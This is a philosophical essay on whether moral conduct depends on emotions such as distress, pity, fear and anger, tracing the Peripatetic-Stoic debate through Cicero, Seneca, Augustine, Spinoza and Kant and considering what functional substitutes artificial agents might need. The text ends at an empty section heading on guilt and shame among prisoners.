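# Whether moral behaviour needs emotions such as grief, pity and fear, and what this means for artificial agents

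## What emotions are and what it means for them to have a function

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral behaviour needs emotions. The Peripatetics, Aristotle's school, thought that grief, pity and fear help people act morally, while the Stoics thought that a sound mind acts better without them. Philosophers and psychologists still argue about this, and the question now matters in practice because artificial agents act on people's behalf. If a person needs remorse to make amends, or fear to take care, then an agent with neither may need something else in their place. What it would need depends on what emotions are and which of their effects matter to good conduct.

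Suppose a man promises to drive a friend to a medical appointment and forgets. That afternoon he finds her message on his phone. He sees at once that he has let her down. He can no longer concentrate on his work, his stomach tightens, he wants to put things right, and he feels awful. He rings her and apologises, and she can hear in his voice that he is upset.

Psychologists call the first step, in which he takes the event to be bad and his own doing, an appraisal. Richard Lazarus, who helped to develop the idea, held that people feel guilt when they see an event as relevant to their goals, as contrary to those goals, as involving a moral transgression and as their own fault. The other parts of the emotion are a shift of attention, a change in the body, a motivation (the wish to put things right), a feeling, and a display that other people can notice. The apology is somewhat different from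 these. Scarantino's *Introduction to Volume I*, in the handbook *Emotion Theory*, uses the same example to explain the difference: crying happens to a person, while apologising is intentional.

An emotion is an episode in which someone appraises something as good or bad for themselves or others, and their attention, motivation, body and usually feelings change. The man's emotion is guilt, which is distress about a wrong one has done, focused on the act and its victim. If he had dwelt on what a hopeless friend he is, his emotion would have been shame, which is distress about oneself as someone seen or judged to be defective.

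### Which part is the emotion?

Researchers have long agreed on this list of ingredients but never on which of them make something an emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) calls this dispute "the problem of parts". Four answers matter for whether moral behaviour needs emotions.

One view is that an emotion is a judgement. The Stoics thought so, and Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum have defended modern versions of the idea. On this view, the man's guilt is his judgement that he has wronged his friend. This explains why emotions are open to argument. If he learns that the clinic had cancelled the appointment anyway, he has a reason to feel less guilty. But people can judge that they have wronged someone, feel nothing and do nothing about it. Emotions can also persist despite contrary judgements, as when someone believes that flying is safe but is still afraid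 to fly.

Christine Tappolet and others compare emotions to perceptions. On this view, fear presents a thing as dangerous much as sight presents it as red, and it can persist against belief as a visual illusion does. A visitor on a glass platform over the Grand Canyon is frightened despite knowing that it will hold, just as a pencil in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Bennett Helm objects that there seems to be something irrational about the fear, because fear moves people to act, whereas seeing the pencil as bent is not irrational.

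William James argued in 1884 that an emotion is a person's awareness of bodily changes as they occur, so people feel sorry because they cry and afraid because they tremble. Walter Cannon replied that the changes in the internal organs during fear and anger are too similar to tell the two emotions apart. Researchers have still not settled how distinct these changes are.

John Dewey had a different objection to James, which was that if anger comes after the blow, it cannot explain the blow. Dewey thought that calling someone angry chiefly means saying that the person is ready to act in certain ways, and the theory of emotions as action tendencies grew from this idea. *Motivational Theories of Emotions in Philosophy and Affective Science* traces the theory's history, and its author, Andrea Scarantino, holds a version of it himself. In his version, guilt makes a person more likely to take actions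 that share the goal of repairing a damaged relationship, without fixing which action the person will take. The man might ring, turn up with flowers, or offer to drive her next week. The theory has trouble with emotions that do not seem to prepare people to act. Grief appears to make people less ready to act in general, and it is hard to name an action that regret prepares them for, since nobody can change the past.

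Whether non-human agents can have emotions depends partly on which of these accounts we accept. If guilt is a judgement, an artificial agent that correctly judges "I have wronged her" may already have it. But if guilt is the awareness of a churning stomach, an agent without a body cannot have it, however well it behaves. Some disagreements about whether machines need emotions are therefore disagreements about what the word "emotion" means.

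### Function and feeling

We can avoid part of this trouble by describing an emotion by its functional role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, and leaving out how it feels. Aristotle wrote that anger can be defined either as the boiling of blood around the heart or as what follows when someone believes he has been slighted and wants revenge. The second definition gives a functional role, so it could be true of a creature with no blood.

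Feeling is the conscious side of the episode, and the man plainly felt his guilt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists now think that emotions typically involve conscious experience but do not require it, though some influential researchers, including Joseph LeDoux and Lisa Feldman Barrett, still identify emotions with conscious experiences. Engineers have mostly adopted the functional description. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Emotion*, define their subject as the integration of emotion states into a system's internal representations and decisions, and add that this does not directly imply that the system feels anything. One of their examples is the iCub robot, which moves more cautiously and cuts back some of its activity as its battery runs down. The behaviour, which no programmer labelled as anxiety, arises because a flat battery would stop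 the robot from finishing its task.

The low-battery routine may be a functional substitute, meaning a mechanism that performs an emotion's function in an agent that lacks the emotion. Whether any substitute can perform all of that function without feeling is a separate and harder question.

Having a function is also different from being accurate. Suppose a customer who has lost his receipt shouts at a blameless clerk until the intimidated clerk gives him a refund. His anger has served his interests, but it has also misrepresented the situation, since nobody had slighted him. In the ancient dispute, the Peripatetics defended emotions as useful, while the Stoics attacked them as false. Both can be true of the same emotion, as they are of the customer's anger.

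Claims about an emotion's function are also hard to test. It is easy to tell a plausible story about the problem that almost any emotion evolved to solve, and evolutionary psychologists have sometimes accepted such stories without enough evidence.

### Five jobs an emotion can do

The work that researchers attribute to emotions falls under roughly five heads, and the forgotten appointment involves all of them.

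- Detecting what matters. Any situation has endless features that a person could attend to. Ronald de Sousa argued that emotions solve this problem by making a few features salient, so that nobody has to work through the irrelevant ones in order to dismiss them. The man's phone held twenty messages that afternoon, and one of them stood out.
- Interrupting and setting priorities. He dropped his work, although nothing in the work itself told him to stop.
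- Motivating. He wanted to repair the damage, and the wish crowded out competing wishes. Nico Frijda, the leading theorist of action tendencies, called this "control precedence".
- Learning from the outcome. Rainer Reisenzein's theory has the mind continually compare new beliefs with old beliefs and with desires. A mismatch registers as surprise or displeasure and prompts the person to revise what they believe and want. The man will probably set an alarm next time.
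- Signalling to others. Robert Frank argued that emotional expressions help people to trust one another because they are hard to fake, so the catch in the man's voice gives his friend some evidence that he will be more reliable in future. Alan Fridlund is more sceptical and thinks that people fit their displays to their audience when they expect to gain by it.

A person or device can do some of these jobs without the others. A calendar that flashes a missed appointment has detected something and interrupted someone, but it has no tendency to make amends. A practised liar can signal guilt without doing any of the other jobs. So whether an agent could do without guilt is several smaller questions, and their answers may differ.

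### Simon's interrupt mechanism

Herbert Simon's *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) gives the most exact account of any of these functions. It responds to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who complained in 1963 that computer programs lacked three characteristics of human thought: it belongs to a cumulative process of growth and development, it begins in close association with emotion, and it almost always serves several motives at once. Simon left growth and development to another paper and set out to show how a model could have the other two.

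Simon began by assuming that the human nervous system does only a few things at a time, and that in a tenth of a second its processes affect perhaps seven familiar items out of everything in memory. A creature with this limit can still serve many goals by putting them in a queue, working on one until the result is good enough, and then moving to the next. Simon said explicitly that queuing goals in this way does not alone require a special mechanism for emotion.

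The queue fails when a goal has a deadline, because a new need must wait for the current task to finish. That is fine in a gentle environment, but the delay can be fatal when a car is coming. So the creature also needs a process that keeps watch almost continuously alongside the main task and can set that task aside when it detects something urgent. The trigger may be an outside event such as a loud noise, a bodily need, or an association in memory, which is presumably what triggers the man's guilt. Simon identified the working of this interrupt system with much of what people call emotional behaviour. He thought that the system also arouses the body and that this arousal produces the feelings, which he largely left out of his theory.

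In his view, emotion usually interrupts behaviour rather than disrupting it. A trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft breaks off what he is doing and starts a long, organised sequence of actions. The alarm disrupts behaviour when it keeps sounding and interrupts the response it triggered.

Simon's remarks on learning are more relevant to the moral question. A novice cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to look at the road. With practice, staying upright becomes part of the task of talking, so the interruptions stop and the signs of emotion fade. Simon extended the point to social life, where other people are the least predictable thing we deal with. An experienced salesman finds customers less stressful because he can foresee their reactions. On this theory, emotion matters most when someone faces an urgent need unprepared, and good preparation makes it less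 necessary. This fits the Stoic view better than one would expect from a paper that gives emotion a function.

Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later developed this idea into a theory that emotions arise when goals are interrupted or conflict with one another. Scarantino suggests that Simon's idea is best read as a way to distinguish emotional from ordinary motivation by its urgency. He also interprets Simon as holding that any information-processing system, including a computer, could have emotional controls. But Simon was more guarded in the 1967 paper, where he said that his subject was "the behavior of humans, not the capabilities of computers". An interrupt is also clearly not enough for an emotion, since hunger interrupts people too, and an ordinary computer interrupts what it is doing at every keystroke, yet nobody takes this for an emotion.

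### Four claims

People who say that morality needs emotion may mean any of four things, in rising order of strength:

1. Emotions help people act well.
2. People cannot act well without them.
3. No agent of any kind could act well without them.
4. Acting morally partly consists in having them.

Someone can accept one of these claims for guilt and reject it for fear, so each claim needs checking separately for each emotion. The claims also need different evidence, and much of the confusion in this area comes from treating evidence for a weak claim as evidence for a strong one.

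The first two claims need different evidence. A pang of guilt may stop a student from cheating in an exam, and a study finding that guilt-prone students cheat less would support the first claim. It would not support the second, since another student may refuse to cheat because it is unfair, and a third may never consider cheating. To establish the second claim, researchers would have to find people who lack guilt, show that they behave worse, and show that nothing else in their make-up could take the place of guilt.

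Even if someone did all that, the third claim would not follow, and Simon's argument illustrates why. If he is right, a human being with a queue of goals and no way to interrupt it would not survive long. But he assumes a narrow span of attention and a world full of deadlines. An agent that could review all its promises every second would not need an interrupt to remind it of one. An agent with limits like ours would need some interrupt, but it remains open whether that interrupt would have to be an emotion.

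The step to the fourth claim fails for another reason. An agent needs some kind of memory to keep promises, but nobody thinks that remembering is part of what makes keeping them good. Emotion might likewise be indispensable only as a means. To see what the fourth claim adds, we can change the story so that the man apologises, pays for a taxi to a new appointment and never forgets again, but feels nothing. Someone who thinks he still owes it to his friend to mind what he did accepts the fourth claim, while someone who thinks she has no complaint left rejects it. Figures on how often remorseful people make amends would not change either person's mind.

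The fourth claim implies the third if "act well" means "act morally", but not if it only means "get the results right". An artificial agent that felt no guilt but reliably repaired the harm it did would refute the third claim on the second reading. It would not show whether people can manage without guilt, and a defender of the fourth claim could say that the agent's conduct was useful but not moral.

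### What "grief" means in the ancient argument

The emotion that the ancient Peripatetics credited with making people repent is usually translated into English as "grief", which suggests mourning. "Distress" is a closer translation of the Greek *lupê* and the Latin *aegritudo*. In *The Passions according to the Classical Stoics*, a compilation of the school's definitions, distress is a newly formed belief that something bad is present, together with the thought that it is right to feel low and shrink from it. Envy, pity and mourning are all kinds of distress. A reviewer in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review describes Cicero's grief for his daughter, Tullia, as one species of the general distress he discusses in his *Tusculan Disputations*.

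Someone who knows they have done wrong believes that something bad is present and feels low about it, so their feeling fits the definition as well as grief over a death does. The Peripatetic claim about repentance therefore concerns what the man felt when he read his friend's message. Evidence that bereaved people lose their readiness to act counts for little against this claim, because they usually have nothing to repair, whereas the man had a telephone call to make.

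## The ancient argument that emotions are useful, and the Stoic answer

The Peripatetic claim about repentance is part of a longer argument for keeping the emotions, which Cicero reports and answers in *Tusculan Disputations* (45 BC). Cicero, a Roman statesman and advocate, belonged to neither school. As a follower of the sceptical Academy, he looked only for the more probable view, and he says the Peripatetics and Stoics are welcome to fight it out. In practice he sides with the Stoics here and calls the Peripatetic position "soft and effeminate", so its defenders might have argued it better than he does.

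### The Peripatetic case

In Cicero's version, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Emotions are natural, and nature gave them to us for a good purpose.
2. They lead people to do useful things. Distress makes wrongdoers feel correction, pity sends people to help those who suffer undeservedly, and fear keeps people diligent.
3. Without the emotions, people would do these things less, or not at all.
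4. The harm that emotions do comes from excess.
5. So people should trim their emotions and not uproot them.

The Peripatetics thought distress was useful because rebuke and disgrace restrain only the people they hurt. Anyone who could bear disgrace without pain would be free to do as he liked. Cicero illustrates this with a scene from a comedy by Afranius, in which a dissolute son cries out that he is wretched and his strict father answers that he may grieve over anything, so long as he grieves. It is enough for the father that something can still hurt his son, whether or not the son understands what he did wrong.

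The Peripatetics' boldest claim was that removing fear would remove all diligence from life, because the people who work hardest are those who dread the law, poverty, disgrace, death and pain. They also defended some less respectable emotions. They said envy is useful when a man sees that someone else has what he lacks. Anger, they argued, is the "whetstone" of courage, and a soldier without it will not be stirred by the thought that his war is just. They said ardent desire sent Plato and Pythagoras to distant countries to learn, and kept the Athenian general Themistocles awake at night thinking about another general's trophies.

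The argument depends mostly on the third step, which Cicero's Peripatetics assert more firmly for some emotions than for others. They say outright that there would be no diligence without fear. About pity they say only that it prompts people to help, which leaves open whether people would help anyway. A Stoic could accept that pity has this effect, provided that something better could also prompt people to help.

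The first step, that nature gave us emotions for a purpose, adds little to the argument. Even if it is true, emotions may serve that purpose badly in a city with courts and magistrates. Cicero's objection to this step is weak, however. He asks how anything natural could become excessive, but hunger is natural and people overeat.

### What the Stoics thought an emotion was

Zeno, who founded the Stoic school, defined an emotion as a movement of the mind contrary to reason and nature, or more briefly as an excessive impulse. Chrysippus, the school's third head, held that emotions are judgements. Diogenes Laertius gives the example of avarice, the supposition that money is a good, in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 translation). The Stoics sorted emotions by whether a person takes something to be good or bad, and whether that thing is present or still to come. They paired most of these emotions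 with a calm counterpart that only a sage has.

| What the person believes | Emotion | The sage's good feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Something good is present | Pleasure | Joy |
| Something good is coming | Desire | Wish |
| Something bad is coming | Fear | Caution |
| Something bad is present | Distress | None |

The Stoics thought a good feeling differs from the corresponding emotion in kind rather than in strength. They held that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. Health, money and life itself are worth choosing, but having them does not make a life good, and losing them does not make it bad. On this view, someone terrified of losing his savings has mistaken a loss for an evil. A sage would look after the money without being afraid.

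The sage is not cold either. Diogenes Laertius lists goodwill and affection as forms of wish, and reverence and modesty as forms of caution. He adds that the Stoics used *apatheia*, or freedom from emotion, both for the sage's condition and for the hardness of a callous person.

The gap in the bottom row matters because it leaves the Stoics with no calm, rational version of remorse or of sorrow for someone else. The sage has no good feeling about a present evil because, in the Stoic view, vice is the only real evil and he is free of it. Cicero notes the gap but does not treat it as a problem.

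On this theory, an emotion also needs the person's agreement. The Stoic definition of distress includes the thought that it is right to be upset, and Cicero adds that mourners even think it their duty. The man who forgot his friend's appointment could give up that thought and still believe that he had done something bad. As evidence that the thought matters, Cicero points to philosophers who know that they are still foolish. By Stoic standards nothing is worse than foolishness, yet they do not lament, because they do not think they ought to. He also describes how the general Pompey's friends saw him fatally wounded, urged on the rowers so as to escape, and began to mourn only when they reached Tyre. Cicero infers that people can put grief aside at will. But he also says that fear prevailed over their grief. If so, one emotion displaced another without anyone choosing to put grief aside.

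The Stoics accepted that people cannot control everything that happens in their minds. In *City of God*, Augustine retells a story about a Stoic philosopher who turned pale during a storm at sea. When a fellow passenger asked him why afterwards, he took out a book by the Stoic Epictetus. According to the book, alarming things make an impression on the mind before reason can act, so even a sage trembles for a moment. Unlike other people, the sage does not then agree that anything terrible is happening, and on this account the philosopher's pallor was not yet fear because he had not agreed either.

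This makes the Stoic view much more plausible. The first impression interrupts whatever a person is doing, much like the interrupt Herbert Simon described. The Stoics would keep this impression, but they object to what most people go on to believe.

### Cicero's replies

Cicero spends most of his reply on anger. He answers the claims about distress and pity in a few sentences each, and in this passage he hardly answers the claim about fear. His reply therefore depends largely on whether what he says about anger also applies to distress, pity and fear.

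Cicero starts with examples of brave men who fight calmly. Gladiators talk and agree terms before a bout. Homer's Ajax goes out cheerfully to meet Hector, who trembles although Ajax shows no rage. Cicero says he could "almost swear" that Scipio Africanus was not angry when he covered a comrade with his shield and ran his sword into the enemy. One true case would show that courage can exist without anger, but Ajax is a character in a poem, and Cicero never saw Scipio fight. Even if the examples are accurate, anger might still help less exceptional soldiers, and Ajax's cheerfulness may itself be an emotion.

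To make the same argument about distress, Cicero would need examples of people who admit wrongdoing and make amends without being upset. He asks why anyone should pity people instead of helping them, and whether we cannot be generous without pity. These are fair questions, but they are not evidence that people who feel no pity help others.

He next replies that drunkenness and madness also make people vigorous. Ajax did his greatest deeds in a frenzy, and nobody concludes that frenzy is good. This refutes anyone who defends anger merely because angry people fight hard. But an angry man is angry with someone about something, and he may calm down when he learns that he was mistaken, whereas correcting a drunk man's beliefs does not make him sober. The Stoics cannot easily deny this difference, since on their own theory anger is a judgement.

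Cicero then draws on his own career as an advocate. He thinks that a speaker should not be angry, though there is no harm in pretending. He is not angry when he writes up a speech after the trial, and he doubts that the actor Aesopus was ever angry on stage. The example shows that someone can give the signal of an emotion without having the rest of it. The Peripatetics had already partly conceded this by allowing that an orator could feign anger as long as it looked real. But the speaker pretends in order to make his hearers angry, so he can do without anger only because they feel it. The pretence might also fail if the jurors knew that he was acting.

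Cicero has two easily confused arguments against moderating the emotions instead of eliminating them. One is that a moderate amount of an evil is still an evil, so praising moderate distress is like praising moderate injustice. This assumes that distress is an evil in any amount, which he has to prove, because the Peripatetics think the right amount is not an evil at all.

The argument works better if we accept the Stoic theory that distress is a false belief that something terrible has happened, because holding a false belief moderately is hardly an improvement. But that defence fails in the case that matters most here, which the Peripatetics had raised. Cicero admits that someone who is upset at his own lack of virtue, as Alcibiades was, is upset about a real evil. He replies that the agitation is bad whatever it is about, but he needs a reason for this, and the Peripatetics have given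 a reason to think otherwise, which is that people who cannot be upset do not take correction.

The second argument is that people cannot stop an emotion at a chosen point once it has begun. Cicero compares someone who tries to limit an emotion to a man who throws himself off the cliff at Leucas and expects to stop when he likes. This is false of many emotions. People get annoyed in a queue, notice it, and let it go. The claim is more plausible for rage or panic, but a Peripatetic could agree that people should keep well away from those.

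Cicero's last reply is that he is asking about the wise. He says the father in the comedy was talking about a dissolute young man, not a person of settled character. He even allows a centurion or a standard-bearer to be angry, since stirring up emotions may be useful "where reason cannot be come at". This concession covers almost everybody, because the Stoics thought that sages were extremely rare and that everyone else was a fool. If the Peripatetics were describing ordinary people, Cicero has given them most of what they wanted.

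Herodes Atticus, a Greek orator of the second century AD, argued for moderating emotions rather than removing them, and gave a reason that Cicero does not consider. Gellius, who heard him speak, reports the argument in *Noctes Atticae* (1927 translation). Herodes said that emotions are bound up with useful powers of the mind, so anyone who removes them may lose those powers as well. He compared such a person to a Thracian who knew nothing of farming, saw his neighbour pruning, and went home and cut down his own vines and olives along with the brambles. Herodes had a motive for saying this, since a Stoic had just criticised him for grieving too much over a boy's death, and his story about vines is not evidence about minds. But he raised a question that evidence could settle, which is whether a person can lose an emotion and keep everything else intact.

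### Seneca and the soldier who will not obey

About a century after Cicero, the Stoic philosopher Seneca, in *To Novatus on Anger*, attacked the idea that anger can be useful as long as reason stays in charge. He quoted Aristotle as saying that anger should serve as a common soldier and not as a commander. Seneca replied that an emotion that reason can control is not anger, because anger is by definition unruly, and that anger beyond the control of reason is as useless as a soldier who ignores the signal to retreat.

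The first half of the Stoic answer depends on how anger is defined. Suppose a woman speaks sharply to a man who is bullying a colleague, feels her pulse racing, and stops as soon as he apologises. Seneca would have to say that she was not angry. Aristotle's followers could accept his definition and say that they were defending the state she was in, whatever it is called.

The second half of the argument assumes that a helper must obey orders to be useful, but some helpers are useful because they don't. A smoke alarm is useful because it goes off without waiting for the cook's permission, and Simon's interrupt is useful for the same reason. Seneca could reply that the alarm is only the first impression, which the Stoics allow, and that he objects to anger that continues to control what someone does afterwards. That seems right, but it also means that the Stoic sage keeps a useful part of the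 emotion.

Seneca also argues that if anger is stronger than reason, reason cannot restrain it, and if anger is weaker, reason can manage without it. But a rider can steer a horse much stronger than she is, and she gets home faster than on foot. He then argues that anger is not a good, because more of a good thing, such as justice, is always better, and more anger is not. This test fails because it would also rule out sleep. He also compares anger to a fever, which occasionally cures an illness although nobody would choose to have one. This comparison rather supports his opponents, since a fever is an excess of the warmth a living body needs.

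He is even less convincing about people who control themselves while angry. He says they manage it only when the anger is already fading or when another emotion, such as fear, has suppressed it. Nobody could refute this, because we have no independent way to tell whether the anger was fading before the person controlled it.

Seneca has a strong case on punishment, though. Anger starts fiercely and soon fades, so two people who did the same thing get different penalties depending on who came first. An angry judge also refuses to listen to evidence and clings to a verdict after it proves wrong. Seneca tells how Socrates said to a slave, "I would beat you if I were not angry", and put off the rebuke until he had calmed down. This is a good reason not to rely on anger where similar cases need similar treatment, but it doesn't show that anger is never useful.

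Seneca also considers the hardest case for his side, a man who sees his father murdered. Seneca says the good man will defend or avenge his father out of duty, not grief. Theophrastus, Aristotle's successor as head of the Peripatetics, thought that good people get angry at injuries to those they love. Seneca answers that people also lose their tempers over a broken glass or a lack of hot water, so anger is poor evidence of love. But this does not show that someone who loved his father could watch the murder without anger, and Theophrastus probably meant that he could not.

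### Augustine asks what the emotion is about

Augustine, the Christian bishop who wrote *City of God* in the early fifth century, thought both sides were asking the wrong question. In Christian ethics, he wrote, we ask why someone is angry or what he fears, not whether he feels anger or fear at all. He saw nothing wrong with anger meant to reform a wrongdoer, or sadness meant to relieve someone's suffering. In his view, emotions are right when they come from loving the right things.

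Judging an emotion by the reason for it is better than judging it by its strength. Augustine would approve if the man who forgot the appointment is upset because his friend missed her treatment, but not if he is even slightly upset because she will tell people that he is unreliable. But a good reason does not guarantee good conduct. A father who rushes his injured child to hospital has good reason to be afraid, and he may still drive through a red light. The Stoics' complaint that emotions cloud judgement applies to him too.

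Augustine also thought that the ancient dispute was largely about words. He argues that the philosopher in the storm would not have turned pale if he had cared nothing for his life, so he must have valued it as much as any Peripatetic did, even if he refused to call it a good. Augustine is close to the truth about fear. The Stoic trembles and then takes care, the Peripatetic is moderately afraid and takes care, and an observer on deck might not be able to tell them apart. But the two schools do disagree about distress and pity. For Augustine, compassion means sharing someone else's misery in a way that moves us to help, and the Stoics have no good feeling to take its place.

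Augustine's own position is closer to the Stoics' than it first appears. He grants that freedom from disturbing emotions would be excellent, but he does not think anyone can attain it in this life. He says that as long as we are weak, we are worse people without these emotions than with them. Someone who feels nothing has lost his humanity without finding peace, because being unable to feel does not make him healthy. Augustine expects fear and grief to disappear in the life to come, but love and joy to remain.

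Augustine says that angels punish without anger, relieve the miserable without sharing their misery, and help people in danger without being afraid. In his view, we call angels angry or compassionate only because they act as we do when we feel those emotions. If such agents are possible, then some agents could act well without anger, pity or fear. Augustine had no evidence about angels, and describing an agent does not show that it could exist. But his example shows that someone can warmly defend human emotions without thinking that every good agent needs them.

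### Emotion as a second best

Cicero, Seneca and Augustine all allow that emotion can improve the conduct of people who fall short of wisdom. Seneca says scornfully that anger gives some help to a slack and cowardly mind, but makes nobody braver except a person who would never have been brave without it. He concludes that anger is a substitute for virtue, not an aid to it. The same observation supports an argument for keeping emotions, which we can call the second-best argument. A perfect agent could do without emotions everything that they make us do, but we are not perfect, and removing them would make us worse.

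Baruch Spinoza gave an especially clear version of the Stoic answer in the seventeenth century. He held that repentance is not a virtue, because it does not arise from reason, and that someone who repents is wretched twice over, first through giving in to a bad desire and then through the pain of regretting it. He also argued that reason could lead us to do anything that a passive emotion leads us to do. A man may clench his fist and bring down his arm because he is angry, but he could also make the same movement because he clearly understands what he is doing. So if people could easily live by reason, desires that spring from passive emotions would be useless.

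But people seldom live by reason, so Spinoza thought that humility, repentance, hope and fear do more good than harm. He argued that proud people who felt none of these emotions would stop at nothing, and nobody could hold them together in a society. On this argument, people need the emotions as a restraint for as long as they are unreasonable. He also argued that people who feel these emotions are much easier to lead towards a life of reason, which suggests that they could eventually leave the emotions behind. Similarly, he thought shame was good in the same way as pain in a wound, which shows that the flesh is not dead.

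Immanuel Kant may have held a similar view. Merritt notes in *Kant and Stoic Affections* that he called the Stoic ideal of apathy "an entirely correct and sublime moral principle". Yet he also told people not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons to spare themselves painful sympathy, because nature gave us such feelings to do what the thought of duty alone might not. *A Good Enough Heart* (Thomason, 2017) reconciles these remarks by arguing that for Kant emotions stand in for reason until it is strong enough, and that he did not want people to cultivate them. Other scholars, including Marcia Baron and Nancy Sherman, think he did want people to cultivate sympathy, because it helps them notice when someone needs them. If they are right, sympathy is more than a temporary substitute for reason, since even a person with a firm sense of duty can fail to notice that someone needs help.

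A committed Peripatetic would reject the second-best argument, even though it recommends keeping the emotions, because the argument accepts the Stoic picture of perfection. Theophrastus said that a good man cannot help being angry with bad men. He seems to have thought that anger at wrongdoing is part of being good, not a way of making up for a weakness. On that view, having the emotion is part of acting morally.

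If we accept the second-best argument, whether it applies to a designed agent depends on which weakness each emotion makes up for. Seneca's coward knows what he ought to do but cannot bring himself to do it. Simon's creature attends to only a few things at a time and would miss what is urgent without emotion. Spinoza's crowd hold back from harming one another only because they are afraid. The dissolute son in the comedy does not care that he has done wrong, and if nothing could hurt him, he would not listen to anyone who told him so.

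An artificial agent need not share all of these weaknesses. It might act on its conclusions without reluctance, and then it would not need anger to stiffen its resolve. It might also check for urgent messages far more often than a person can. But Cicero's sage has foreseen everything that can happen to a human being, and no designer can promise that a machine will have comparable foresight. The designers may also have given it the wrong goals, in which case it resembles the son more than the sage. The sage can do without distress because all his judgements are true. The Peripatetics worried about the man who feels no distress but whose judgements are false, because he does wrong and cannot feel a rebuke. People would need some other way to correct an artificial agent in his position.

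## Grief over one's own wrongdoing, and repentance

A lorry driver is keeping to the speed limit when a child runs out between two parked cars. He brakes at once but hits and kills her. The police find that he did nothing wrong. Bernard Williams discussed a driver like this in *Moral Luck* (1976), and the case helps to distinguish several emotions that people often treat as one.

Williams used the term agent-regret for the regret people feel about harm because they caused it, whether or not they were to blame. Suppose a lorry driver kills a girl in an accident that was not his fault. A passenger in the lorry would regret the accident, and so would anyone who read about it. The driver would regret it too, but he would also think "I killed her", and he may want to do something for her parents even though he owes them nothing.

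If the driver had been reading a text message, he would have had reason to feel guilt as well. Remorse is guilt over a serious wrong, focused on the victim and accompanied by a wish that one had not done it, though many writers use "remorse" and "guilt" interchangeably. Shame would shift his attention from the girl to what sort of man he is or what his neighbours think of him. Psychologists often use "regret" more narrowly, for the discomfort of seeing that another choice would have turned out better. In that sense, a motorist who is fined can regret speeding without feeling guilty.

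Williams noticed that when a driver has run over a girl through no fault of his own, people will try to talk him out of his agent-regret, and that they are right to try. But they would have doubts about a driver who agreed with them too readily. He might not care about the girl. Also, nobody at the roadside knows yet whether he was at fault, and a man who clears himself within a minute would probably do the same if he had been reading a message while driving. Agent-regret keeps a driver from deciding too quickly that he was blameless.

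The Stoics would say that the driver has nothing to be distressed about, because the only real evil is vice and he has shown none. That is hard to accept, but they are right that his distress is not a sign of wrongdoing. A self-driving lorry could get the practical benefit of such distress by following a rule to treat every death as possibly its own fault until someone has investigated.

### Alcibiades weeps

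The Stoics had most trouble with someone distressed about a fault he really has. Cicero gives an example while comparing ways of consoling people. Cleanthes, the second head of the Stoic school, thought that a comforter should prove that what his friend laments is not an evil. This might help someone who has lost money. But Socrates had convinced Alcibiades, a young Athenian of the highest rank, that he was no better than a porter, and Alcibiades begged him in tears to make him virtuous. Cleanthes could hardly tell Alcibiades that nothing was wrong, since the Stoics held that virtue is the only good, and Alcibiades lacked it.

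Chrysippus had another method, persuading the mourner that he has no duty to grieve. If it worked on anyone, it would work on Alcibiades, but it is unclear why a Stoic should want to calm him.

In *Stoic Apatheia Reconsidered*, a 2026 draft, Simon Shogry explains that on the Stoic theory, Alcibiades' distress combines two beliefs. The first, that his bad character is bad, is true. The second is that it is appropriate for his soul to "contract", the Stoic term for the pain of distress. So if his emotion is a mistake, the mistake must be in the second belief.

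Alcibiades's case is not unusual. The Stoics defined regret as grief over things one has done, in the belief that they were one's own errors. Shogry points out that "error" could mean an act that came from a bad character, an act that the situation did not call for, or a missed chance to get rich. A merchant who regrets an honest sale because he could have cheated the buyer thinks he has made the last kind of error, and his regret is entirely false, whereas one who regrets having cheated the buyer has the facts right.

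Scholars disagree about whether the second belief can ever be true. Rachana Kamtekar thinks it is always false, which would mean that nobody should feel remorse. Margaret Graver (2007), in *Stoicism and Emotion*, thinks that distress at one's own faults can come from true beliefs. She gives it the same standing as an ordinary person's other appropriate actions, and concludes that the Stoic reasons for expecting emotions to disappear from a perfect mind do not apply to this distress. On her reading, the sage has no vices to feel pain about, but he could agree that pain would be the right response if he had any.

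Graver's reading makes the Stoic position more sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with Cicero, who writes that a contraction of the mind can never be right, although an elation may be. Cicero was summarising a school he did not belong to, so he may have overstated its view, but anyone who accepts Graver's reading still has to explain why he wrote this.

Shogry grants that Alcibiades is wrong to think that he should be in pain, but argues that the pain does him no harm as a learner. He relies on a remark by Chrysippus, preserved by Plutarch, that some cases of fear, grief and deception "harm us but do not make us worse". To explain the part about deception, he imagines a patient called Billy who will take the medicine he needs only after having a useless serum. A wise doctor gives Billy a placebo and tells him it is the serum. Billy now has one more false belief, but it leads him to take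 the medicine. Alcibiades, conversely, has gained a true belief about vice, but given his character, he can't yet hold it without also believing that he ought to suffer. He is still better off than if he were weeping over lost money.

Shogry's account is ingenious, but he admits that parts of it are speculative, and Plutarch does not explain which cases of grief Chrysippus had in mind. It also concedes less than the Peripatetics wanted, since they thought that the pain itself made people accept correction. In Shogry's version, the insight brings Alcibiades closer to virtue and the pain is a side effect, so if Shogry is right, a person who could see his faults without pain would lose nothing.

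Alcibiades is poor evidence for the Peripatetics. In Plato's *Symposium* he says that only Socrates makes him feel ashamed, that he gives in to the crowd's flattery as soon as he leaves, and that he therefore runs away from Socrates when he can. He was distressed about the right thing, but his distress led him to avoid the person who pointed it out. The historical Alcibiades later changed sides more than once in the war between Athens and Sparta.

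Saint Paul took up this problem in his second letter to the Corinthians. He had hurt them with an earlier letter, and he described what they felt as *lupê*, the Stoics' word for distress. He told them that "godly grief" produces repentance and worldly grief produces death (2 Corinthians 7:10). He listed what their grief had led to, including eagerness to clear themselves, indignation, fear and zeal. Unlike the Stoics, Paul was glad of the pain, but he would not have agreed with the father in the Roman comedy, who did not mind what his son grieved about.

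Paul's distinction is useful only if we can tell the two kinds of grief apart before seeing what they lead to. Otherwise "good grief leads to repentance" is true by definition. Psychologists think they can do this by asking whether people are distressed about what they did or about themselves.

### Guilt and shame among prisoners

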